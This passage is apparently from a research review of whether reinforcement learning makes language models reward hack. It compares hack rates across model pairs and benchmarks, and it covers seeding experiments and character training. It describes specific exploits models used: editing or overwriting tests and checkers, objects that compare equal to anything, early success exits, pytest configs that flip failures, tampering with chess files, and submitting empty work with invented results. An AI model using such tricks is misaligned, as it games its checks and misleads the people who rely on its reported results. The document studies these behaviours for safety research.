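*Physics of RL*, a blog post on toy models of training, looks at a more general habit called reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and then acts on that reasoning. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. In the extreme case, it could just memorise a good action for every training task. The question is when reward-seeking would win anyway. On a given task, the model's average reward is

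J = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The "reward-seeking skill" a is the average reward of those attempts, and the "local skill" b is the average reward of the others. Local skills are rules of thumb that work on one task and may be useless on the next. Both skills improve with practice, so the one that the model uses more often improves faster, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Each also has a "learnability", which sets how quickly it improves for a given amount of practice.

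On a single task, a rare habit of reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and become common before the local skill catches up. Or it may start with no advantage but be so easy to learn that it soon earns more. If the local skill catches up first, reward-seeking loses its advantage while still rare.

Training on more tasks favors reward-seeking if the habit transfers between tasks and local skills don't. *Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking prevails over local skills. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start of training, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

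A simplified version shows why. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.5 more than the local skill on every task until the local skill catches up, which takes ten units of time. The total advantage per task is 5. If the habit transfers perfectly, policy-gradient training on N tasks lowers 1/p by about 5N over that time, where p is the probability of reward-seeking and is small. Reward-seeking therefore takes over if 5N is larger than the initial 1/p. A habit that starts at one in 1,000 needs about 200 tasks, and one that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 2,000.

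Under the replicator equation, the same advantage would add 5N to the logarithm of the odds, and two tasks would be enough in both cases. So the number of tasks needed depends heavily on the learning rule, and it isn't clear which rule better describes the training of a large network with clipped updates and shared weights.

*Physics of RL* also describes simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and in how much they had in common. These simulations showed the same general pattern. Only the slopes are worth comparing, not the absolute numbers, because the author rescaled the simulations to give comparable results at one starting point.

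Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays the same. This may be because, as in the toy model, spreading a fixed number of rollouts over more tasks gives each task-specific skill less practice, while a habit that works everywhere still benefits from every rollout.

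It is too early to say whether this happens in large training runs. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during training in versions of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3 and did not find this increase.

Even if varied training selects for general habits, it may not favour reward-seeking in particular. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour any widely useful skill, including the honest ones developers want. Another reader suggested that context-specific drives might be easier to learn, because they bring the most effective strategies to mind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible apply equally to several other motives that do well in training.

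*Physics of RL* lists further assumptions that are probably unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and simply adds up the transfer from different tasks. It also assumes that getting better at a task honestly doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. But a reward-seeking model that knows how to fix a bug can get a high score by fixing it. According to *Physics of RL*, allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

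### Where selection and conditioning part

In both views, the starting model plays a large role. If developers make a hack rarer before reinforcement learning, they should expect it to be less common afterwards, or at least to appear later in training.

The conditioning and selection views differ on what else affects the result. Under exact conditioning, the path training takes has no effect. In the selection models, the result can also depend on batch size, luck in the first few steps, how quickly the model learns to do the work honestly, and which other tasks are in the training set. The author version of conditioning also lets one task affect another, and this effect is hard to distinguish from transfer through shared weights. However, under the author version, a model that learns to hack should also take on other traits of people who cheat. Selection alone would spread those traits only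 if they tended to occur in successful rollouts or if the network's weights happened to link them to hacking.

The comparison with natural selection has limits. *Fixed or just hidden?* points out that a model has no genes and doesn't reproduce, and that training can create behaviours that were not there before. Mutations are no more likely to occur because they would be useful, whereas gradient-based training changes behaviour in the direction that raises expected reward. Penalising behaviour that a monitor catches could therefore create new behaviour that escapes the monitor, as well as favour existing behaviour that does. If this happens often, selection among existing traits describes only part of what training does, and the search view accounts for the rest.

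The models are also far from being a reliable guide for developers. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the framework from *Physics of RL* to consider removing knowledge about graders from a model. Removing details of specific training environments would probably make reward-seeking rarer and less skilful in those environments. Removing general knowledge about oversight is riskier, in Puria's view, because a worse motive might replace reward-seeking. For example, a model that follows automated graders to the letter might start following people's requests to the letter too if it could no longer tell the two situations apart.

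*Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on models built for the purpose, because checking each assumption in an existing large run would be too difficult. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to show some reward-seeking, then train it on single tasks to measure how fast the reward-seeking grows and how well it transfers. They would then train on progressively larger sets of tasks. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to start at a lower level and still become dominant as the number of tasks increases.

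## Does reinforcement learning make the same model hack more?

The simplest way to see whether training makes a model hack more is to run the same tests on it before and after. Outsiders can do this only when a developer releases both versions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found four such pairs of open models and compared them on their test suite, which includes the data-entry task with the empty article file.

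### Four pairs of open models

Three of the suite's eight settings involve code, including data entry. In the other two, the model gets a programming problem from LiveCodeBench and a set of unit tests, one of which expects a wrong output. The model has three attempts and counts as gaming the specification if its program passes every test, including the wrong one. One of these settings uses easy problems and the other hard ones.

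The remaining five settings involve no programming. A customer-service agent can send the link for rating its performance to friendly customers but not to rude ones. An email assistant can hide a colleague's message recommending a better assistant. A sales agent that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter can log an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to someone else. In the two multiple-choice settings, the model reads in its prompt that a particular wrong answer or a misaligned action will get a high score.

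The pairs were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The Olmo models were tested in every setting except data entry, because they had not been trained to use tools. In each pair, the later model gamed its tests more often. The average rate rose by 32% for Olmo, 56% for DeepSeek, and more for the other two pairs, up to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the rest. These increases are relative, so a 301% rise could take a rate from about 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%.

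The Olmo pair is the weakest comparison. Its earlier model had already been trained on reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the later models in two of the other pairs. If that reasoning reflected a tendency to hack, the earlier Olmo model could have learned it by imitation, which would make the measured rise smaller. The later Olmo model was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole 32%.

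The other pairs have milder versions of the same problem. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model rather than the finished V3, and also used supervised training on worked reasoning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes that major developers made reinforcement learning with automatic grading a standard part of training from R1 onwards. Mistral released Medium 3 some months after R1, so this "before" model may already have had some of the training the comparison is meant to test.

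Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much six leading models could reason before acting. All six hacked more overall at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with reasoning switched off as with it on. Longer reasoning at test time therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between the earlier and later models.

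### Absolute rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives absolute rates for a related DeepSeek comparison. Agents clean data, search through logs or speed up code in several steps, in a workspace that contains shortcuts such as a file of precomputed answers. Automatic rules search the record of each trial for exploits. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of trials (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). In one trial, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

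V3 completed 77.8% of the tasks correctly and R1-Zero 81.2%, so V3 was not simply too weak to do the work. But the two models were trained separately from the same base model, which Thaman did not test. V3's developers had fine-tuned it mainly on example answers, which may have made it less likely to hack than the base model. The gap could therefore reflect both more hacking by R1-Zero and less by V3 than by the base model, and Thaman treats the comparison as observational. Thaman also reports a gap in each of four kinds of task, but a single exploit in the number of trials described would produce a higher rate than the 0.4–0.8% reported for V3, so the overall figures are safer to use.

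*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows individual models through their training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen3-8B's hack rate rose from 3% after supervised training to 17% after reinforcement learning in an environment where it could override the checker. On HumanEval the models hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead, so they carried over a general habit of hacking rather than the particular trick. This comparison is stronger evidence than the sibling comparison because it isolates the reinforcement learning stage, but it doesn't show what the supervised stage contributed.

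Reinforcement learning does not always make a model hack more. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack was harder than expected, even with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. Qwen3-8B belongs to that family, so the result seems to depend on the training environment as well as the model.

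### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures hacking without the usual inspection of code or transcripts, by using tests that no honest solution can pass. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software. A "one-off" change replaces the expected value in a single test with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change adds a test that requires a different result from the same input, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. The prompt instructs the model being tested to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any that are flawed. Since the model can then pass only by hacking, its pass rate equals its hack rate.

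GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Replacing a loose prompt with the strict one lowered the pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3. Giving models a way to hand the problem to a person lowered the pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

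In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to hack the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. Thaman found more hacking on harder variants, with V3's rate rising from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The two results are compatible. Thaman's harder variants made honest work more difficult without changing the available exploits. In ImpossibleBench, honest work always fails, so an easier original may mainly help models understand the code well enough to hack it.

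Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that inconsistent tests can prompt a model to make a repair and disclose it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty test and added comments explaining why the original couldn't be right. The model disobeyed an instruction not to edit the tests, but it was hardly trying to deceive anyone. The LiveCodeBench settings in the four-pair comparison also rely on a wrong test, so the objection applies to part of the 301% rise.

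Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally hacked more, although newer Claude models hacked less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. They tested finished products, which differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the results can't show how much that training contributed.

### Chess, then and now

In early 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research asked models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models played black and could type commands into the computer running the game, according to Fortune (2025). TIME reports hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack in 37% of them and R1 in 11%. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and changed the file that recorded the position. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials.

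GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack only when the researchers prompted them to. o1-preview and R1, which hacked without prompting, were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that training seemed to be the cause. But o1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview were also reasoning models, and none hacked without hints. Volkov suggested that OpenAI had tightened its models' guardrails, and o1-preview did hack less often than it had in the preliminary tests. A released model may therefore have a low hacking rate because its developer suppressed the hacking later, or because reinforcement learning never produced it.

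A 2026 version by Dean Valentine gives the agent access to a chess engine and counts any request to it during the game as cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated this test with 20 games for each model and prompt. When the prompt asked for a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When they changed one sentence to ask about chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Astra's sixfold drop was larger than the effect of reasoning training in any of the four open pairs.

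Malmqvist (2025) had already found such sensitivity to wording in *Winning at All Cost*, which described an unwinnable game of tic-tac-toe to o1, o3-mini and R1 and asked what they would do. With no system prompt, the models never proposed editing the game's files. When the system prompt told them that they always find a creative way to win, they proposed it 77.3% of the time.

Phan and colleagues' own benchmark uses tasks that look possible and includes planted clues to a way of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average score across the ten categories, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. The software around the model also affected scores. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine of the categories with its developer's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly warns against pooling hack rates from different tests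 or treating differences between models as evidence of a general effect of scale.

### What else training changes

Training can raise a model's measured hack rate by making it more capable, even if its tendency to hack stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that the earlier models in their pairs sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry for hacking to be possible. The LiveCodeBench settings have a similar problem, because a program counts as a hack only if it passes all the correct tests as well as the wrong one. Suppose a model special-cases the wrong test 30% of the time both before and after training, and training raises its chance of passing the other tests from 20% to 80%. If the two are independent, its measured hack rate rises from 6% to 24%, an increase of 300%.

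The large rise in coding therefore probably overstates the change in willingness. The 43% rise outside coding is better evidence, since choosing a wrong answer or leaving out a link takes little skill. Phan and colleagues also tried to separate opportunity from willingness. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Opportunity explains only part of the difference in hacking, though this comparison is between generations of models, not stages of one training run.

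Later models also put more of their thinking into words. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw them mention more often that they could score well on the data-entry task without knowing what the missing file said. The earlier models may have relied on the same fact without writing it down, so the transcripts are weak evidence that training taught the models to think about grading. The hack rates aren't distorted by this because they depend on what models do.

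Training can also change how a model follows instructions. The sales prompt makes reaching the quota the agent's "top priority" but only tells it to avoid discounts above 10%. A model that takes its stated priority more literally would log more invalid sales, even if it were no more inclined to seek a high score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some evidence that following instructions more literally is not the whole explanation. In its environment, a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

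The gaming scores for customer service and email also have a small upward bias. Each score is the difference between two rates, with negative differences set to zero, so random variation can give a slightly positive score to a model with no tendency to game.

### Why all three views can accept the rise

A rate can rise by 32% or 170% only if it starts above zero. Even allowing for that bias, the earlier models in the four pairs almost certainly did some hacking, so reinforcement learning did not have to introduce it.

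The conditioning view predicts this early rise if some training tasks reward hacks. The author version also explains why hacking would spread to sales and customer service, since the model becomes more likely to write as someone who cheats. On the selection view, a trait the model already had became more common because it earned reward or tended to occur in successful rollouts. Someone who holds the search view can accept both accounts of the early rise and add that longer training would eventually produce hacks that the earlier model practically never tried.

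The size of the rise doesn't help much in deciding between the two views either, because each has enough adjustable quantities, such as the share of training tasks with exploitable graders, to fit a much smaller or larger rise. If we used V3's rate for R1-Zero's starting model, going from 0.6% to 13.9% would multiply the odds of hacking by about 27. In the earlier example of an honest solver who passes 70% of tasks and a cheater who always passes, ten tasks would be enough to raise the odds that much. Under the replicator equation, a hack with a reward advantage of 0.2 would take about 16 units of time. Staged search can produce far larger changes.

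A further limitation is that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues decided in advance what would count as gaming in each setting, and deliberately chose exploits that weaker models could carry out. This makes the rates comparable, but a strategy that only the later model could find would either go uncounted or be counted together with the familiar ones.

Sorting the hacks by method would be more informative. Zhong and colleagues did this for their conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Over 79% of the hacks by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used objects that compare as equal to anything, and functions that record earlier calls and change their answer the next time. Researchers could sort a model's hacks this way before and after reinforcement learning. If every method increased in proportion, that would support conditioning. If one method grew at the expense of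 the others, that would suggest selection. If a method appeared after training but was missing even from a very large sample of the earlier model's attempts, it could have come from search.

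## Must the hack already be present in the model?

The most direct test is to control what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can give one copy of a model examples or descriptions of a hack, leave another copy alone, and train both on tasks with the same weakness. If only the first copy learns to hack, the model probably needed to have the hack already, at least for a training run of that length.

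### A number puzzle with an editable checker

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The puzzle comes as two Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other holds the function that checks the answer. The model has to return both files in full, so it can change anything in either.

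Each attempt gets two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the returned answer, and the researchers trained the model on this score plus a basic reward for correct formatting. The true reward, which they recorded but did not use in training, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. They counted an attempt as a hack if it earned the proxy reward but not the true one, so they did not have to judge the model's intentions.

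The set-up makes hacking easy to discover by chance. The prompt tells the model that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. The model also has to retype the target every time, so changing a single number can turn a failure into a pass.

Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters went straight into reinforcement learning. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six only got better at the puzzle. By the end, the 3B model was hacking in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target and never by altering the checker.

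In one example, the model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried three sums, concluded that the problem might contain an error, and settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which is 175, then wrote 175 in place of the target. Its reasoning contains no mention of fooling anyone, and a student who was out of ideas might do much the same. The hack also differed only slightly from an honest failure, so the starting model could easily have produced it occasionally.

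The six models that did not hack are weaker evidence than they seem, because their runs were short. Each model made at most 160,000 attempts, so a hack with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have had at most a 15% chance of appearing in any one model's run.

### Seeding with cheating examples

The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it had occasionally rewritten the checker to accept anything, and these solutions passed too. About 1.2% of the final set, or roughly 190 examples, were hacks.

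After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning raised the hack rates of the most susceptible models within about 100 steps. The hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% of attempts during training, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time in the final test.

The researchers then removed the cheating examples and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B. Its hack rate stayed near zero throughout, and it ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. The about 190 cheating examples therefore made the difference between a model that nearly always cheated and one that hardly ever did. Both the conditioning view and the selection view predict this result. A proponent of the search view could answer that 190 examples is very little seeding, and that a much longer run might have needed none.

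*Countdown-Code* doesn't show whether the hack came from people. The smaller models were imitating o4-mini, itself a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. o4-mini may have learned to rewrite checkers from human code or from its own reinforcement learning.

Seeding also seems to affect which hack a model uses. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checker in nearly all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Given the same puzzle with target 57, it reasoned that it could override the test and left the answer empty. *Countdown-Code* attributes the difference from the 3B model's method to the examples. That is likely, but the two models differ in size, so some of the difference could come from the models themselves.

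The hack rate of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after training on the same examples, and the rates of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test it.

### More cheating, or less honest practice?

To test whether the resistant models had been trained on too few hacks, the researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on smaller sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of attempts at every percentage, but reached that rate sooner when the data contained more hacks. With 5% hacks in the data, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B's at about 19%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both models reached rates of roughly 45–52%.

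*Countdown-Code* concludes that the proportion of cheating examples is what matters. But its sweep fixed the size of the training set, so the proportion and the number of cheating examples rose together, and their effects can't be separated. Comparing the sweep with the earlier experiment is more helpful. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on 15,599 examples, about 190 of them hacks, and about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples, 100 of them hacks. The smaller set contained roughly half as many hacks but far fewer honest solutions.

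Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time without fine-tuning, but only 19% after fine-tuning on 100 hacks and 1,900 correct solutions. The correct solutions apparently reduced hacking more than the hacks increased it. The selection view can explain this, because a model that can already solve the puzzle has less to gain by cheating.

### Models that gave up correct solutions

As the seeded Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B earned more proxy reward, their true reward fell, so they were cheating on puzzles they had been able to solve.

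The ratio test roughly measures how far this is from exact conditioning. If Qwen2.5-7B had started with the same mix of successes as its examples, it would have produced about one hack for every 82 correct solutions. In the final test it hacked 96.3% of the time, or at least 26 hacks for every correct solution, so the ratio would have shifted more than 2,000-fold.

The fall in true reward is enough to reach the same conclusion without knowing the starting ratio. Conditioning on a pass scales up every passing output, so a correct solution can never become less likely. A KL penalty doesn't change this. At the optimum, a passing output's probability is multiplied by

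exp(1/β) / Z

and Z is an average of exp(r/β), which can't be larger than exp(1/β). The factor is therefore at least 1. So if the true reward on a puzzle falls during training, training has done something other than condition on passing that puzzle. This check is useful because it needs no estimate of how often the starting model hacks.

Conditioning on an author could still explain the fall. Suppose an honest author solves 78% of the puzzles, as the model trained on clean data eventually did, and a cheater passes them all. If the odds of the cheater against the honest author start at 1 to 82, they would become even after about 18 passes. An equally simple explanation, on the selection view, is that the same rewritten checker works on every puzzle, while each correct answer works on only one.

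### Three hacks planted in documents

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a larger experiment with more realistic programming tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models and tools to try to reproduce an Anthropic study. By their account, models that learned to hack in Anthropic's own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

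The Institute's team used programming-contest problems and left the grader open to three hacks. A model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a pytest configuration file that changed failed results to passes. Capable models had already used similar tricks elsewhere. The team also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which made rewards for honest solutions rarer.

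The team taught the models about the three hacks through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented articles, papers and blog posts. They used about 70,000 documents describing the hacks to train four models: the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The Olmo models came straight from pretraining, whereas OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models further after pretraining. The team then briefly instruction-tuned all four.

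Before reinforcement learning, the team asked the models general questions about reward hacking. Models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. The documents had therefore added knowledge of the hacks, though some of the original models evidently had a little already.

On programming problems with no hint in the prompt, the original models never hacked, while the models trained on documents did so at a rate that Golechha and colleagues describe as non-zero but extremely small.

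Reinforcement learning then made both Olmo models hack reliably in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in either run. For the Olmo models, training on documents that told them about the hacks was enough for reinforcement learning to produce hacking, even though the prompts contained no examples and the models almost never hacked at the start.

It is less clear that the documents were necessary. The team disabled the hacks in its control runs, so those runs show what honest training does to the models, but not whether an Olmo model that had never read the documents would have found the hacks by itself.

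The GPT-OSS models' failure to learn to hack is also hard to interpret. They were capable of hacking, since they learned to do it when the team combined the documents with a description of the hacks in the prompt. OpenAI's earlier training may have made them less inclined to try, or good enough at the problems that hacking had little advantage.

### The effect of the KL penalty

In a separate set of runs, the Institute's team skipped the documents and described the hacks in the prompt, while asking the models not to use them. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on all four models, and every model learned to hack under most of these settings. They also tested weights up to 0.1 on the 32B Olmo model. Lower weights led to faster and more consistent hacking, as did plain, detailed descriptions of the hacks.

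The direction of this result fits the conditioning view, which predicts that a stronger penalty will suppress hacking. But passing the tests earned 4 points in these runs, and even a penalty weight of 0.02 would subtract only about 0.28 points for turning a one-in-a-million hack into a certainty. The optimum would be to hack in either case, although GRPO-style rescaling of rewards makes this comparison rough. The penalty probably mattered by slowing the model's progress toward that optimum, an effect on speed that this calculation doesn't capture. Because the prompt already described the hacks, the sweep can't show how a penalty affects hacks that a model has to come up with itself.

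Individual runs could also be erratic. In one run, a 32B Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In some long runs, the reward collapsed nearly to zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly. The team has no explanation for this.

### Did the hackers become worse in other ways?

The author version of conditioning predicts that a model that learns to hack will also pick up other traits of people who cheat. The Institute's results support this only weakly. After the document training and reinforcement learning, the four Olmo runs averaged about 6% to 13% on a set of misalignment tests. Most of that came from one test, about framing a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. On broad questions designed to reveal bad intentions, the rates were only 2–4%.

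The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in the control run with no hacks to find. Training on documents about cheating models raised the 32B model's misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. So some of the bad behaviour may have come from those documents, and some from training in general.

### Reading about hacking without seeing it done

The Institute's documents explained particular tricks, but those in an earlier Anthropic experiment contained no demonstrations of hacking and only described what kind of model Claude was. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of invented documents with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one portraying Claude as a model that always hacks when it can and the other as a model that never does.

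Training on the documents shifted behaviour in the expected direction in most of Hu and colleagues' models. Given a set of slightly leading requests, the largest model hacked in 4.7% of responses before this training, 9.1% after training on documents stating that Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on documents stating that Claude doesn't. The hacks were mild, such as a gushing product review that ignored the product's faults, and Hu and colleagues warn that an innocent answer could sometimes meet the criteria for a hack.

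For blatant hacks the effect was tiny. Haiku, a smaller model, received programming problems along with the grading code, which had a weakness that let the model overwrite the test function. Comments in the code pointed out this weakness. Haiku tried to overwrite the function in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% with the documents about Claude hacking. Realistic later training brought the rate to zero or close to it.

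Even at a rate of 0.02%, though, a run as long as R1-Zero's would contain about a thousand attempts to overwrite the tests, before counting any increase caused by reward.

Hu and colleagues also found signs of a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not detect. They took models trained on the documents and gave them supervised training, after which the models reasoned very little about reward. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded both honest answers and hacks. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

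This gives some support to the worry that text about reward hacking will influence later models. But the experiment used a very large amount of text, up to 150 million tokens of documents on a single theme, and placed it at the end of pretraining. A few thousand news articles scattered through trillions of tokens might have much less effect.

### How rare is too rare?

The Institute's Olmo models started with an extremely small hack rate and still learned to hack. Lai and colleagues, in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, saw the same with a planted habit of calling an outside program, which started at 0.2% or less. In one run, the rate during training stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Anyone watching only the first 144 steps would have concluded that the habit wasn't there. But a copy of the model with a more weakly planted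 habit never developed it over the same 600 steps of training.

There seems to be a threshold, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured one in a small artificial world. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million written-out puzzle games. In each game a familiar tool, such as a key, usually opens an obstacle, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool will work. After the key has failed twice, the better choice is to switch. Because the researchers wrote all the training text, they knew exactly how often it showed a switch at that point. The games contained nothing to hack, but they raise the same question of whether training can find a rare action.

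Most runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the text, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in at most 1 of 232. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. This resembles the rich-get-richer effect in Geodesic's toy models.

The best predictor was the number of groups of rollouts in which at least one attempt would make the switch and win. The researchers calculated this number before training from the starting model's probabilities. If q is the chance that one attempt switches and wins, and a run has G groups of N attempts, the expected number is

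G · [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

which is close to GNq, the total number of attempts times q, when q is small. About 35 expected groups gave even odds of learning the switch. With 10 the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 about nine in ten. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, almost exactly as predicted.

The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers say the figure of 35 is specific to their set-up. Taken as a rough guide, it means a hack would have to work about once in 150,000 attempts to succeed 35 times in a run the length of R1-Zero's, and about once in 4,600 attempts in the *Countdown-Code* runs. A model could therefore learn to hack in the longer run but not in the shorter one, even with the same prior.

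Showing that a hack is absent therefore takes many samples. If researchers see no hacks in 1,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To be reasonably sure that it is below one in 150,000, they would need about 450,000 samples without a hack. This limit applies to any statement that the original models "never" hacked.

EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with less sampling. Its researchers trained a copy of a model to produce exploits and used the copy's reasoning to begin the original model's attempts. They then corrected for how unlikely the original was to begin that way. The method found exploits, but early in training it underestimated their rates by orders of magnitude.

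Even a good estimate of the starting rate wouldn't be enough to predict when hacking will rise sharply. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model that hardly hacks at first may find an exploit during training and soon use it often, and that the rise can come at different times in repeated runs of the same recipe.

### Character training before hackable tasks

If hacking depended mainly on a model's disposition, teaching it firmly not to hack should prevent it from learning to. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote a short constitution (a list of rules for the model's character) that included "Never Game an Evaluation", and taught it to the model in three stages, using invented documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning with another model scoring how well the answers followed the rules.

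After the lessons, the models hacked less than the original model in conversational tasks that openly stated a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contained words like "grateful". But they hacked about as often as the original model on one set of impossible programming tasks.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models in programming environments that all rewarded hacking. The original GPT-OSS-20B's hacking rate on impossible contest problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Filling about a quarter of each training step with questions about the constitution did not reduce their hacking on the impossible programming tasks. The character training kept more of its effect on unfamiliar tasks, and on the conversational tasks the models still hacked only about half as often as the original.

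This result is compatible with *Countdown-Code*, where cleaning the training data kept hacking near zero. Removing cheating examples kept a particular hack out of the model's attempts, whereas teaching a rule in conversation seems to have left hacks in programming attempts, where they could be rewarded. A starting rate of a few percent is also far higher than the rates that were enough for the Olmo models. A rule would have to make hacking thousands of times rarer, on the tasks where it is rewarded, before hacks stopped appearing in training.

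The study covers one model of one size, and every programming environment it used was hackable. The same rule might hold up better in ordinary training, where most tasks reward honest work.

The Institute could not get GPT-OSS 20B to learn to hack from documents, but the same model learned to hack here without any seeding. So its earlier resistance came at least partly from the tasks, the hacks or the training method, and was not a fixed property of the model.

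### Knowing, trying and being inclined

In these experiments, a hack can be "present" in a model in several senses. The Olmo models had learned about the three hacks from the documents but hardly ever used them. Hu and colleagues' models had an inclination to hack, in the sense that they had learned that Claude is the sort of model that hacks, but they had not seen how it is done. Reinforcement learning can reward only a successful attempt at a hack, not knowledge of it or an inclination toward it.

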